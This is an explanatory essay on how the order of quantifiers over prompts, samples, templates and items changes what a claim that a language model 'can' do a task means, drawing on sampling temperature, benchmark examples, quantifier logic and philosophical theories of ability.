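# Quantifier order over prompts and samples in claims about what language models can do

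## What a capability claim leaves unstated

A capability claim states that an AI model can perform some kind of task, as in "The model can add two-digit numbers." The models discussed here are language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. Developers make capability claims when they release a model, and researchers test them using collections of problems called benchmarks. Governments want to know whether such claims are true for dangerous tasks, such as designing a pathogen.

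The claim would need no clarification if it were about a pocket calculator, which has one way to enter a sum and gives the same result every time. A language model accepts the same sum in many wordings, and its accuracy depends on the wording. Even with a fixed wording, it can answer correctly in one random draw and incorrectly in another. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on which sums it covers, under which wordings, and in how many of the draws. In English, a speaker can make the claim without specifying any of these. Logicians call words like "some", "most" and "all" quantifiers, and a *reading* of a capability claim is one way of supplying the missing quantifiers in a stated order.

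### Which sums, which wordings

Even "two-digit numbers" is imprecise. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the "2 digit addition" test of OpenAI's GPT-3 used pairs of whole numbers picked at random from 0 to 99. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 1,900 contain at least one single-digit number, so nearly a fifth of the questions were probably easier than the test's name suggests. GPT-3 scored 100% on 2,000 such sums, but only when the prompt included worked examples, which is known as few-shot prompting. With no examples, the same model scored 76.9%, according to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), so whether it could reliably add two-digit numbers depended on whether the prompt included examples.

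Much newer models show the same sensitivity. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 arithmetic problems in four formats: in digits ("44 + 22 ="), and spelled out in English, Spanish and Italian. Each prompt included a solved example in the same format to indicate the task. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The problems included subtraction and three-digit numbers, and the models were fairly small and lacked the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so these figures are a poor guide to what the leading systems of late 2026 would score. Smaller changes can matter too. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that grouping the digits of a number in an unfamiliar way can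 significantly lower accuracy.

### Items, prompts, templates

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, have a useful distinction for this. For the capability of adding two-digit numbers, a *query* is a pair of numbers (x, y), and success means an output that matches x + y. A pair of numbers is not yet something to type into a language model. Somebody has to turn it into text, and Harding and Sharadin use the term *prompting strategy* for the procedure that does so, for example:

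(x, y) ↦ What is x + y?

A prompting strategy is any function from queries to model inputs. Different strategies can turn the same query into different inputs, and the model may do well on some and badly on others.

From here on, an *item* is one task instance with a success condition, such as 48 + 76 with the answer 124. Harding and Sharadin call this a query. A *prompt* is one concrete text that poses an item to the model, so "What is 48 + 76?" and "Forty-eight plus seventy-six equals" are two prompts for one item. A *template* is a fixed wording that yields a prompt for any item inserted into it. "What is 48 + 76?" and "What is 31 + 25?" are two prompts from one template.

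An experiment in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) has exactly this structure. Dalton put each of 384 addition problems with two, four or six digits into two templates, one asking for the bare answer and one asking for step-by-step reasoning first, for a total of 768 prompts. The final version of the model, the small open Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, scored 86.9% with the first template and 93.1% with the second. With the reasoning template, 32 items went from wrong to right and 14 went from right to wrong, which the six-point gap does not show.

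These percentages also depend on what counts as an attempt. The model sometimes kept generating text without finishing, especially on six-digit sums. Dalton compared the templates only on the 291 items where both prompts led to a completed response, which excluded 65 of the 128 six-digit sums. That is reasonable for a study of how the model reasons, but someone who needs the sums done would presumably count an unfinished response as a failure, and would get different percentages from the same outputs.

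### From a prompt to a probability distribution

Why can one prompt give a right answer and then a wrong one? A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A formula called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The number T is the *temperature*, a setting outside the model's learned parameters. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a toy vocabulary of four tokens:

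| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Their four tokens are actions of a customer-service agent, but the same probabilities could apply to answers to a sum. Suppose the prompt is "What is 48 + 76?" and the candidates are 124, 114, 134 and 125, in that order, each a single token. At T = 1 the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.637 selects 124, one from 0.637 up to 0.839 selects 114, and a higher one selects 134 or 125. With the same model and prompt, a draw of 0.41 gives the right answer, while a draw of 0.70 gives 114, the result of forgetting to carry the one.

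A *sample* is one output drawn at random from the model for a given prompt and fixed settings. Most outputs run to many tokens. The software appends each chosen token to the text, and the model then scores the vocabulary again. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. One token chosen by chance early in a chain of reasoning can change everything after it. Even single-letter answers can vary. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports low consistency when small models answer the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly.

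Lowering the temperature makes the model's highest-scoring answer more frequent, whether or not it is correct. In the example, that answer is 124, which is correct, and its chance rises from 0.637 to 0.869 when T falls from 1 to 0.5. If the model instead scored 114 highest and 124 second, the same change would cut the chance of a right answer from 0.202 to 0.087, while raising T from 1 to 2 would lift it to 0.255.

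A *seed* is the starting value for the algorithm that generates the random-looking sequence of numbers used in sampling. Repeating a run with the same seed, prompt, model, settings and underlying arithmetic produces the same draws and therefore the same output. The seed determines which sample appears without changing the probabilities. Ten such runs with one seed amount to one sample seen ten times, so a report of ten successes out of ten is evidence of only one success.

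### Deterministic decoding

Decoding is the step that picks tokens from the model's probabilities. *Deterministic decoding* makes the output a fixed function of the prompt, so a prompt either always succeeds or always fails. Its simplest form, greedy decoding, takes the highest-scoring token at every step, and software usually does this when the user sets the temperature to zero. A prompt that always fails under greedy decoding can still succeed fairly often under another setting. In the unfavourable version of the example, greedy decoding never produces 124, although random sampling at T = 1 would produce it about one time in five.

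Real services fall short of this ideal. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which the company asked a large open model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The responses differed because servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load, and a different batch size can change the order in which the same numbers are added. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the last digits of a token's score and flip which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Once Thinking Machines had made the order independent of the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. The problem persisted in November 2026, when *How Much Determinism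 Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) described the same flips between requests processed alone and requests processed in a batch.

Users of commercial models often can't control the sampling settings. OpenAI has offered a seed parameter but promised only a "best effort" at repeatable outputs. According to the model marketplace OpenRouter, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user sets. These limits make it less clear what counts as "the model". Harding and Sharadin identify it with its architecture and learned parameters, and treat temperature, sampling procedure and seed as background conditions of the test. They add that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations can reasonably count as part of the model. By that standard, a temperature that nobody outside the company can change is arguably part of what outsiders are testing. Whether settings count as part of the model or as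 background conditions, a capability claim should specify them.

### The success rate of a prompt

With the settings fixed, each prompt x has a *success rate*, written p(x) or just p, which is the probability that a sample for that prompt succeeds. It is the total probability of all the outputs that meet the success condition. If the model reasons in words before it answers, many different texts end in 124, and p includes the probability of each one.

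A single output is not enough to determine p. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes running each prompt about 100 times under the same conditions when testing models on data-science tasks. If 64 of the 100 outputs succeed, the estimate of p is 0.64.

An item has a success rate only once someone words it as a particular prompt, and two wordings of one item can have very different rates. Every sample comes from a particular prompt, so a hundred more samples from "What is 48 + 76?" provide no direct evidence about the Italian version. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10.56% and 33.70% of the total variance to differences among outputs of one model for one prompt. A researcher who compares two prompts using a single output from each may therefore mistake chance variation for an effect of the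 prompt. According to the study, those percentages may well be different for arithmetic or code.

### Some, all and most

Logicians write "some", meaning at least one, as ∃ and "all", meaning without exception, as ∀. When x stands for a prompt, ∃x means "there is a prompt x such that" and ∀x means "for every prompt x". One success is enough to prove a "some" claim, while an "all" claim is false if there is even one failure.

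A claim about "some prompt" or "all prompts" needs to specify which prompts count. If any text may serve as a prompt, then "The answer is 124. What is 48 + 76?" counts, and nearly every model succeeds under some prompt. "All prompts" would include wordings so garbled that no model could succeed. Claims about samples need a limit too. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the decoder discards unlikely tokens, almost any answer will eventually appear, even from a model that is very bad at arithmetic. A claim that "some sample" succeeds is therefore informative only if it gives the number of draws, as in "at least one of ten".

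"Most" needs two further things. One is a *threshold*, written τ, which is the share that counts as "most" or "reliably". In everyday speech any share over half counts as most, but an accountant would want τ far closer to 1. Harding and Sharadin point out that the right threshold depends on the capability, and that for one like producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern.

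The other is a population to count over. For samples, this is the distribution of outputs, which the model and its settings determine, so "most samples succeed" means p(x) ≥ τ. Nothing comparable exists for prompts. There are endlessly many ways to ask for a sum, and someone has to decide which ones count and how heavily. Suppose a model adds correctly in digits and in English but fails in Spanish and Italian. It succeeds in half of the four formats, which is not most of them. But if 95 of every 100 users type digits, it succeeds on most of the prompts it receives. Both counts are correct, but the first weights the formats equally and the second weights them by use. Items need a population too, as the single-digit numbers in GPT-3's test showed.

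A capability claim can specify all of this. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who study how to transfer capabilities between models, define a capability relative to a distribution of queries Q, a distribution of prompts P and a baseline τ. A model has the capability if its average score over both distributions is significantly above τ and remains so after minor rewording. An average is only one way to combine prompts and samples, and "most" is another, but readers of their definition at least know which details to ask for.

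Now fix one item, a population of prompts X, a threshold τ and a number of draws k. Write S(x, s) for "sample s from prompt x succeeds", and Most for "a share of at least τ". "The model can do it" might then mean either of these:

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Some prompt succeeds on most samples. | ∃x Most s: S(x, s), which is to say p(x) ≥ τ for at least one x in X |
| Most prompts succeed on some sample. | Most x ∃s: S(x, s), with s running over k samples from each x in X |

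## How the order changes the claim

Either of these two readings can be true when the other is false. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts for the item 48 + 76 on two models. With model A, one prompt has a success rate of 0.95 and the other nine never succeed. With model B, each of the ten has a success rate of 0.10.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates of the ten prompts | one at 0.95, nine at 0 | ten at 0.10 |
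| Average success rate | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| Some prompt succeeds on most samples | true | false |
| Most prompts succeed at least once in 20 samples | false | almost certainly true |

A tester who picked one prompt at random and drew one sample would see a success about one time in ten from either model, but the two readings distinguish the models. If "most" means more than half, Model A's good prompt succeeds on most samples, and this would still be true if "most" meant 95%. None of Model B's prompts comes close to succeeding on half of its samples.

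For the second reading, the tester draws 20 samples for each prompt. One of B's prompts fails 20 times in a row with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so it succeeds at least once with probability 0.88. In 99.6% of such tests, at least six of B's ten prompts succeed at least once. Nine of A's prompts fail however many samples the tester draws. B's result depends heavily on the number of draws. With five per prompt, each prompt's chance of succeeding at least once drops to 0.41, and the claim would usually be false.

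So neither claim entails the other, because A satisfies only the first and B satisfies only the second. A model with all ten prompts at 0.95 would satisfy both, and one with all ten at 0 would satisfy neither.

### Changing the domains and changing the order

The two readings differ in which quantifier applies to which domain. In the first, "some" applies to the prompts and "most" to the samples, and in the second they are swapped. Both readings start with a prompt and then look at the samples from it, so the order of the domains stays the same. The order of "some" and "most" does differ in the wording, but describing the difference that way doesn't distinguish swapping the quantifiers from reordering the domains.

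LibreTexts' logic textbook chapter *Some Examples of Multiple Quantification* has sentences about love that show the difference between exchanging two quantifiers and reversing their order. Exchanging the quantifiers between the lovers and the loved turns "One person loves everyone" into "Everyone loves someone." Neither sentence follows from the other. Reversing only the order, with each quantifier keeping its domain, turns the original into "Everyone is loved by someone or other." This does follow from the original, since the person who loves everyone loves both Adam and Eve. It is weaker, because it would also be true if one person loved Adam and a different one loved Eve.

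The same reversal for prompts and samples would give "For most samples, some prompt succeeds." This makes no sense until the samples from different prompts are matched up, because a reply to "What is 48 + 76?" is not also a reply to the Italian version. The simplest way to match them is to work in *rounds*, running every prompt once in each round. Ten prompts and twenty rounds give a grid of ten rows and twenty columns, with a success or a failure in each cell.

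On such a grid, "Some prompt works in every round" entails "In every round, some prompt works," because the same prompt works each time. The converse fails. If prompt 1 works only in odd-numbered rounds and prompt 2 only in even-numbered ones, every round has a prompt that works, but neither prompt works in every round. *The Order of Mixed Quantifiers*, a University of Washington handout for logic students, gives the general rule that a sentence beginning ∃∀ implies its ∀∃ counterpart but not conversely, while two quantifiers of the same kind can go in either order.

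The order of the quantifiers determines whether the choice of prompt may depend on the round. If the same prompt works in every round, a user can find it once and keep using it. If each round has some prompt that works, but not necessarily the same one, the user can't know in advance which to use. To benefit, the user would have to run all ten prompts each round and recognise a correct answer.

*Scope Dominance with Generalized Quantifiers* (Ben-Avi and Winter, 2009) reviews known results on which quantifier reversals preserve truth. It gives a theorem for finite domains that covers quantifiers like "some", "most" and "all", which can't become false when more cases succeed. Apart from trivial quantifiers, a reversal is guaranteed to preserve truth if and only if the original order has "some" first or "every" second. So if some prompt works in most rounds, then most rounds have a prompt that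 works. And if most prompts each work in every round, then in every round most prompts work. The converse of each inference is invalid.

Ordinary English often leaves the order of quantifiers open. In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, Kamath, Schuster and colleagues compare "Every conference attendee ate a Big Mac" with "Every conference attendee attended a networking event." The grammar is the same, but readers picture many burgers and a single event because of what they know about burgers and events. Few people have comparable knowledge about prompts, so a reader of "In every round, a prompt worked" can only guess whether the same prompt worked each time.

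### The best prompt and the luckiest prompt

The entailment from "some prompt works in every round" to "in every round some prompt works" has a counterpart for probabilities. When a tester runs each prompt once,

maxₓ p(x) ≤ P(at least one prompt succeeds).

The chance that at least one prompt succeeds is at least as high as the best prompt's chance of success, because whenever the best prompt succeeds, at least one prompt has succeeded. In the first case, the tester draws a sample for every prompt and then looks for a success, while in the second the tester picks one prompt before drawing.

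If the draws are independent, the right-hand side equals 1 − ∏ₓ(1 − p(x)). For model B this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65, compared with 0.10 for its best single prompt. For model A both sides are 0.95 because the nine useless prompts add nothing, but the two claims still differ in meaning. The University of Texas at Austin's *when does quantifier order matter* gives a similar example, in which "There is something that everyone hates" and "Everyone hates something" are both true because everyone hates flu.

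The figure of 0.65 depends on the assumption of independence, which B's success rates alone don't guarantee. Suppose each prompt calls for a one-token answer, and the software draws one random number between 0 and 1 in each round and uses it for all ten prompts. If every prompt yields 124 when the number is below 0.10, all ten succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success is only 0.10. If instead prompt 1 yields 124 for numbers below 0.10, prompt 2 for numbers from 0.10 up to 0.20, and so on, exactly one prompt succeeds in every round, and the chance is 1. Every prompt has a success rate of 0.10 in both cases, but "In every round, some prompt works" is true of B only in the second.

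A claim that starts with the rounds must therefore specify, in addition to the success rates, whether the draws for different prompts within a round are independent or share a seed. A claim that starts with the prompts, such as "Some prompt succeeds on most samples," needs only the success rates, because it concerns each prompt's samples separately.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, gave several models the same random numbers, which in practice means the same seed. This changes how the models' outputs pair up, but it doesn't change each model's own output probabilities or the expected difference in accuracy between two models. Because chance contributes less to the measured difference, a tester may need fewer samples to estimate it, up to 75% fewer in their experiments. When they compared models by which of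 two gave the better answer, sharing the random numbers could alter the win rates and even the ranking of three or more models.

Their argument should carry over to prompts, because the sampler uses only the token probabilities and the random numbers, regardless of which prompt produced the probabilities. For example, suppose a model gives the right answer to a true-or-false question a probability of 0.10 and the wrong answer 0.90 under all ten prompts. With a shared seed, all ten prompts produce the same answer in each round, so the chance of at least one success falls from 0.65 under independent sampling to 0.10. With long chains of reasoning, the texts would soon diverge, and the result is harder to predict.

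### Most prompts in most rounds

Two "some"s can trade places, and so can two "all"s. It is tempting to expect the same of two "most"s, but a grid of three prompts and three rounds is enough to refute it:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | success | success | failure |
| Prompt 2 | success | failure | success |
| Prompt 3 | failure | failure | failure |

Prompts 1 and 2 each succeed in two of the three rounds, so most prompts succeed in most rounds. But only round 1 has two successes, so it is false that in most rounds most prompts succeed. This is the smallest grid on which "most" differs from "all" for both prompts and rounds, because with only two of either, "more than half" would mean both.

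The effect is larger with realistic numbers. Suppose six of ten prompts each have a success rate of 0.6 and the other four never succeed. Most prompts then succeed on most samples. But if the draws are independent, most prompts succeed in the same round only when all six do, which has a probability of 0.6⁶, or about 0.05. Someone who ran all ten prompts once and counted a majority of successes as a pass would record a fail about 95% of the time.

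The mismatch can also run the other way, as in Anscombe's paradox from voting theory. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates it with five voters and three yes-or-no proposals. Two voters favour all three proposals. Each of the other three favours only one, and no two of them favour the same one. Every proposal passes by three votes to two, yet three of the five voters disagree with most of the outcomes. If the voters are prompts, the proposals are rounds and a vote in favour is a success, then in every round most prompts succeed, but only two of the five prompts succeed in most rounds. This happens even though 9 of the 15 attempts succeed.

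A high enough overall success rate rules out such conflicts. Baharav and colleagues extend an earlier result, Wagner's rule of three-fourths, by which the paradox can't occur if the majorities on the issues average at least three-quarters. For prompts and rounds, the reasoning is short and works for any threshold τ. Suppose it is false that at least a share τ of the prompts succeed in at least a share τ of the rounds. Then more than 1 − τ of the prompts each fail in more than 1 − τ of the rounds, so failures fill more than (1 − τ)² of the grid. The same argument works with the rounds first. Hence both orders are true whenever the overall share of successes is at least

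1 − (1 − τ)².

This is 0.75 for τ = 0.5 and 0.99 for τ = 0.9, so when "most" is defined strictly, a tester can ignore the order only within a very narrow range.

Swapping the order of two "most" quantifiers can change a claim, and the same is true of nearly all quantifiers that depend only on how many cases there are of each kind. Westerståhl proved in *Self-Commuting Quantifiers* that, apart from trivial ones, the only exceptions are "some", "all" and, on finite domains, "an odd number of" and "an even number of". Order doesn't matter for "an odd number of" because an odd number of prompts succeed in an odd number of rounds exactly when the whole grid of prompts and rounds contains an odd number of successes, and that total is the same whether counted by rows or by columns.

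"Most prompts, most rounds" has two further readings in which neither domain comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) describes both in general terms. The first reading counts pairs. "People usually are grateful to firemen who rescue them," for example, can mean that most pairs of a rescued person and a rescuer involve gratitude. On this reading, the claim is false for the grid above, because only 4 of the 9 cells are successes. The second is the natural reading of the claim that most boys in one class and most girls in another "have all dated each other." It requires a group containing most of the prompts and a group containing most of the rounds, such that the model succeeds on every prompt in the first group in every round of the second.

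This last reading entails both ordered readings and is stronger than the two combined. If three prompts are run in three rounds and each prompt fails in exactly one round, different for each prompt, then every prompt succeeds in most rounds, and in every round, most prompts succeed. But any two prompts both succeed in only one round, so no suitable pair of groups exists.

### One template for all items, or one for each

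The examples so far involve a single item. A benchmark has many, and the template can be chosen once for the whole benchmark or separately for each item. "One template works for every item" and "Every item has some template that works" differ in the same way as the claims about prompts and rounds. Here nobody has to construct the grid, because any template can be used with any item.

| | 48 + 76 | 31 + 25 |
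|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | success | failure |
| Template 2 | failure | success |

The best single template scores 50%, but the score is 100% if each item may have its own template. When two templates together solve every item, the gap can't be larger than this, because one of them must solve at least half. With ten templates, the best one might solve only a tenth of the items.

The gap can be much smaller in practice. In Dalton's addition test, the better template scored 93.1%, and the other got 14 items right that the better one missed. At least one of the two therefore worked for 285 of the 291 compared items, or 97.9%. To benefit from that extra accuracy, a user would need a way to tell which sums were among the 14.

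Researchers who study prompts usually choose a template first and then apply it to every question. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, place the same text in front of every question in a task and describe this as standard practice. This convention limits how much a prompt can help by giving away the answer. If every question may have its own prompt, putting "The answer is 124." before "What is 48 + 76?", and doing the same for other questions, can push the score towards 100% without any arithmetic. Used as a template, "The answer is 124." helps only with sums that come to 124. Yu and colleagues also prove a related theorem. When the added text is extremely long compared with the answer, a model that answers one question correctly will give that answer almost the same probability for any other question of the same length that ends in the same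 token. The theorem assumes that the answer is longer than the question, so it doesn't literally apply to short sums.

Reversing this order without justification is an old mistake. The University of Arkansas' *The Quantifier Shift Fallacy* finds it in Thomas Aquinas, who argued that because each thing fails to exist at some time, there was a time when nothing existed. Its everyday example matches the case of templates almost exactly. Every class at the university has a teacher, but it doesn't follow that one teacher teaches every class.

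### Entailments and denials

With only "some" and "all", prompts and rounds allow six different readings. Each one entails those it leads down to:

```
              Every prompt works in every round.
                 /                          \
   Some prompt works                  In some round,
   in every round.                    every prompt works.
          |                                  |
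   In every round,                    Every prompt works
   some prompt works.                 in some round.
                 \                          /
              Some prompt works in some round.
```

No claim in the diagram entails one above it or one on the other branch. The upper claim on the left has the form that some philosophers give to claims about ability, with options in place of prompts and outcomes in place of rounds. The diagram also helps explain models A and B. "Some prompt succeeds on most samples" relaxes the upper claim on the left by replacing "every" with "most". "Most prompts succeed on some sample" relaxes the lower claim on the right in the same way. These relaxed claims sit on different branches, so it is unsurprising that a model can satisfy either without the other.

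Each "can" claim has a corresponding "cannot" claim, which you get by swapping "some" and "every" throughout, keeping the domains in the same order, and changing success to failure. If the claim uses "most", its denial depends on the threshold.

| "Can" | "Cannot" |
|---|---|
| Some prompt succeeds on most samples. | Every prompt falls short: p(x) < τ for all x. |
| Most prompts succeed on some sample. | More than 1 − τ of the prompts fail on all k samples. |
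| Some prompt works in every round. | Every prompt fails in some round. |
| In every round, some prompt works. | In some round, every prompt fails. |
| One template works for every item. | Every template fails on some item. |
| Every item has a template that works. | On some item, every template fails. |

One tester could report that model A can do the sum and another that it cannot, and both would be right if the first meant the top row and the second meant the row below it. For model B, the verdicts would be reversed. The testers contradict each other only if they use the same reading. This is harder to notice in English because a denial can be ambiguous even when it names the domain. Kamath and colleagues give the example "Sita doesn't like a classmate of hers," which may mean that she likes none of them or that there is one she dislikes. "The model doesn't solve this with a prompt from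 our list" is ambiguous in the same way.

With a high threshold, a prompt can also fail to be reliable without coming close to reliably failing. If τ = 0.9, a prompt is not reliable if more than 10% of its samples fail. A prompt with a success rate of 0.85 therefore misses the threshold, even though most of its samples succeed.

Denial also reverses the entailments. The weakest "can" claim in the diagram, that some prompt works in some round, has the strongest denial, that no prompt works in any round. Establishing that denial refutes all six claims. A single failure refutes the strongest claim, that every prompt works in every round, but leaves the other five open.

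To show that some prompt has a success rate of at least τ, a tester needs to find only one such prompt, but to deny it, the tester has to rule out every prompt in the population. That is easy for a list of ten prompts, but the population may be every text up to some length. For a single item with one correct output, Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some added text of limited length can raise the probability of that output to a given level. A proposed text is therefore quick to check, but deciding whether a suitable one exists is, in general, as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof relies on specially constructed models, so the question may be simple for a particular real model and an easy sum.

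## What theories of ability say "can" requires

Logic determines how these readings relate to one another, but not which of them "can" expresses. Philosophers and linguists have argued about that for decades, usually in discussing what people can do. Their theories differ in which quantifiers they use and what those quantifiers range over.

On the simplest theory, someone can do a thing if they do it in some possible case. Which cases count depends on the context, in particular on the facts the speaker holds fixed. Logicians call the cases that count *accessible*. In 1976, David Lewis gave the example of speaking Finnish. An ape can't do it, because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis could if we hold fixed only those facts about him, but not if we also hold fixed that he had never learned Finnish. Mandelkern (2024), in *The existential theory and Kenny’s challenges*, traces how this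 theory became the default view. The closest counterpart for a language model is ∃x ∃s, "Some prompt succeeds on some sample."

### Success by luck

If this theory is right, people can do whatever they actually do, because whatever happens is possible. In 1976, the philosopher Anthony Kenny accepted this only for tasks too difficult to do by luck. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without being able to hit it. Kenny never knew whether "seize" was an exception to the rule of "i" before "e", so he guessed and was right half the time. In his view, he couldn't spell the word even when he spelled it correctly.

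A defender of the theory might reply that lucky cases are abnormal and should not be accessible. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, test this reply on Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard. Hitting the bullseye would be abnormal for her, but uttering "The world is everything that is the case" would be at least as abnormal, and she clearly can do that because she speaks English. Excluding the lucky throws also makes "Susie can't hit the bullseye" true, which seems wrong when she still might hit it.

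Kenny's third example is worse for the theory because the problem arises whichever cases are accessible. Given a pack of cards face down, he could draw a card that was either red or black, but he could not draw a red card on request, or a black one. If "can" means "does so in some accessible case", then there is an accessible case in which he draws a red-or-black card. If that card is red, the theory implies that he can draw a red card, and if it is black, the theory implies that he can draw a black one. Kenny denies both claims. To make both false, a defender of the theory would have to exclude every case in which he draws a red card and every case in which he draws a black one, which would leave no case in which he draws a red-or-black card.

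A threshold on probability avoids the problem. Half the cards are red and half are black, so a draw gives each colour with probability 0.5 and one or the other with probability 1. If "can" requires a probability of at least 0.9, Kenny can draw a card that is red or black, but he cannot draw a particular colour on request, as he said. Similarly, a model that answered "What is 48 + 76?" with 124 half the time and 114 the other half would reliably give one of those two answers, but not either one in particular.

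### An option that guarantees success

Mark Brown's *On the Logic of Ability* (1988) uses two quantifiers instead of one. Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* describes the structure as a possibility operator over a necessity operator. An agent has several options, and each option corresponds to a set of cases, because the outcome also depends on things outside the agent's control. The agent can do something if at least one of these sets contains only cases in which the agent does it. The quantifier order is "some set, every case", or ∃∀.

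This gives the right result for both the cards and the hopeless darts player. Taking the top card corresponds to a set of cases that differ in what that card is. The card is red or black in all of them, but red in only some and black in the others. The same is true of every other card in the pack. The darts player has no throw that hits the bullseye in every case.

Kenny's spelling example is harder to handle. Writing "e" before "i" always produces the correct spelling of "seize", so he had an option that guaranteed success, but he didn't know which of his two options it was. Brown's pattern therefore needs some restriction on which options count.

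Mandelkern and colleagues raise a different objection, that Brown's pattern makes denials of ability much too weak. "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie" means that she will eat one whatever she tries to do. It is the denial of "Ginger can refrain from eating another cookie," which on Brown's pattern means that some option leads, in every case, to her not eating one. Denying that gives only "Whatever Ginger does, there is some case in which she eats one," which amounts to saying that she might eat one.

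Mandelkern and colleagues' own theory, the *act conditional analysis*, starts from G. E. Moore's 1912 proposal that people can do what they would do if they tried. To evaluate "if she tried", they consider the one possible case in which she tries that is most like the actual case. If a skilled golfer tries an easy shot and misses, the most similar case in which he tries is the actual one. Moore's proposal then implies that he was unable to make the shot, which seems wrong. Mandelkern and colleagues require only that some available action would have brought success if he had tried it. If a freak gust of wind blew the ball off course, and aiming to the right of a certain tree would have corrected for it, then on their theory he was able to make the shot.

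The word "available" also deals with the speller's problem. In an example they credit to Timothy Williamson, Lizzie faces 100 buttons, one of which wins a prize. She can press any of them, but she doesn't know which one wins, so it sounds wrong to say that she is able to win. On their account, an action normally counts as available only if the agent knows that it is a way to reach the goal. They also recognise a more objective reading, on which a bystander could truthfully say, "Lizzie can win; she just has to push the seventh button."

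Someone with a list of 100 templates, only one of which works, is in Lizzie's position. They can get the sum done on the objective reading, but not on the reading that takes account of what they know.

A claim about a single occasion requires some action that would succeed in the one case that would result from it. It is often unsettled what that case would be. If Susie threw a dart at the bullseye, nothing determines whether she would hit it, so Mandelkern and colleagues count "Susie can hit the bullseye" as neither clearly true nor clearly false. General claims, such as "Mary can touch her nose with her tongue," are true if, in a suitable proportion of normal circumstances, some available action would bring success. Here "most" comes before "some", so the action may differ between circumstances, as the prompt may between rounds in "In most rounds, some prompt works." Unlike the user in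 that example, a person usually knows which action suits the circumstances.

### A high enough proportion

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, replaces "some" and "all" with a proportion. On this *success view*, an agent can do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. A darts player can hit the bullseye if enough of the possible attempts succeed. Jaster calls this proportion the *modal success rate* and distinguishes it from the track record, the share of actual attempts that succeeded. The track record is only evidence of the modal success rate, just as a run of samples is only evidence of p.

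The context sets both the threshold and the relevant situations. Kenny's modal success rate for spelling "seize" is 0.5, which would be too low in a spelling test. His rate is also 0.5 for drawing a red card, but 1 for drawing a red-or-black card, so any threshold above one half gives the verdicts he wanted. The view also explains how one person can be better at something than another. A single "some" can't explain this, because one success in one case satisfies it.

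The proportion exists only if there are some situations in which the person intends to perform the action. Someone in a straitjacket can intend to raise an arm but always fails, so the proportion is zero. Someone in a coma can't form the intention, so the proportion is zero divided by zero. Jaster concludes that neither person is able to raise an arm, but for different reasons.

Proportions are hard to define here because the sets are often infinite. In Jaster's example, the ability to jump, possible attempts can differ only in the length of a hair, and since length varies continuously, there are infinitely many attempts. Infinitely many of them succeed, and dividing infinity by infinity doesn't give a useful proportion. Counting points on a line raises the same problem, since there are as many points between 0 and 0.1 as between 0 and 1. The two intervals still differ in length, and measure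 theory generalizes this notion of size. Jaster suggests measuring sets of situations by how similar the situations are to each other, or working with probabilities from the start, and admits that finding a suitable measure is far from trivial.

For a language model, this problem is already solved for samples, because the proportion that succeed is p. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, but almost all of them are gibberish, so weighting them equally would be useless and the tester still has to choose the weights.

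### The case for "some"

Philosophers disagree about whether luck matters to ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so, but intentional ability also requires some control over the result.

Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, argues that "can" is ambiguous in a similar way and that both senses fit the "some case" theory. In Schwarz's example, Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. She can dial that number, so in a weak sense she can open the safe. Schwarz calls this *effective* ability, and accidental success is enough for it. In the stronger, *transparent* sense she can't open the safe, because no decision she could make would give her good reason to believe that it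 will open. Transparent ability still requires only one accessible case, but the success in that case must not be an accident from the agent's own point of view.

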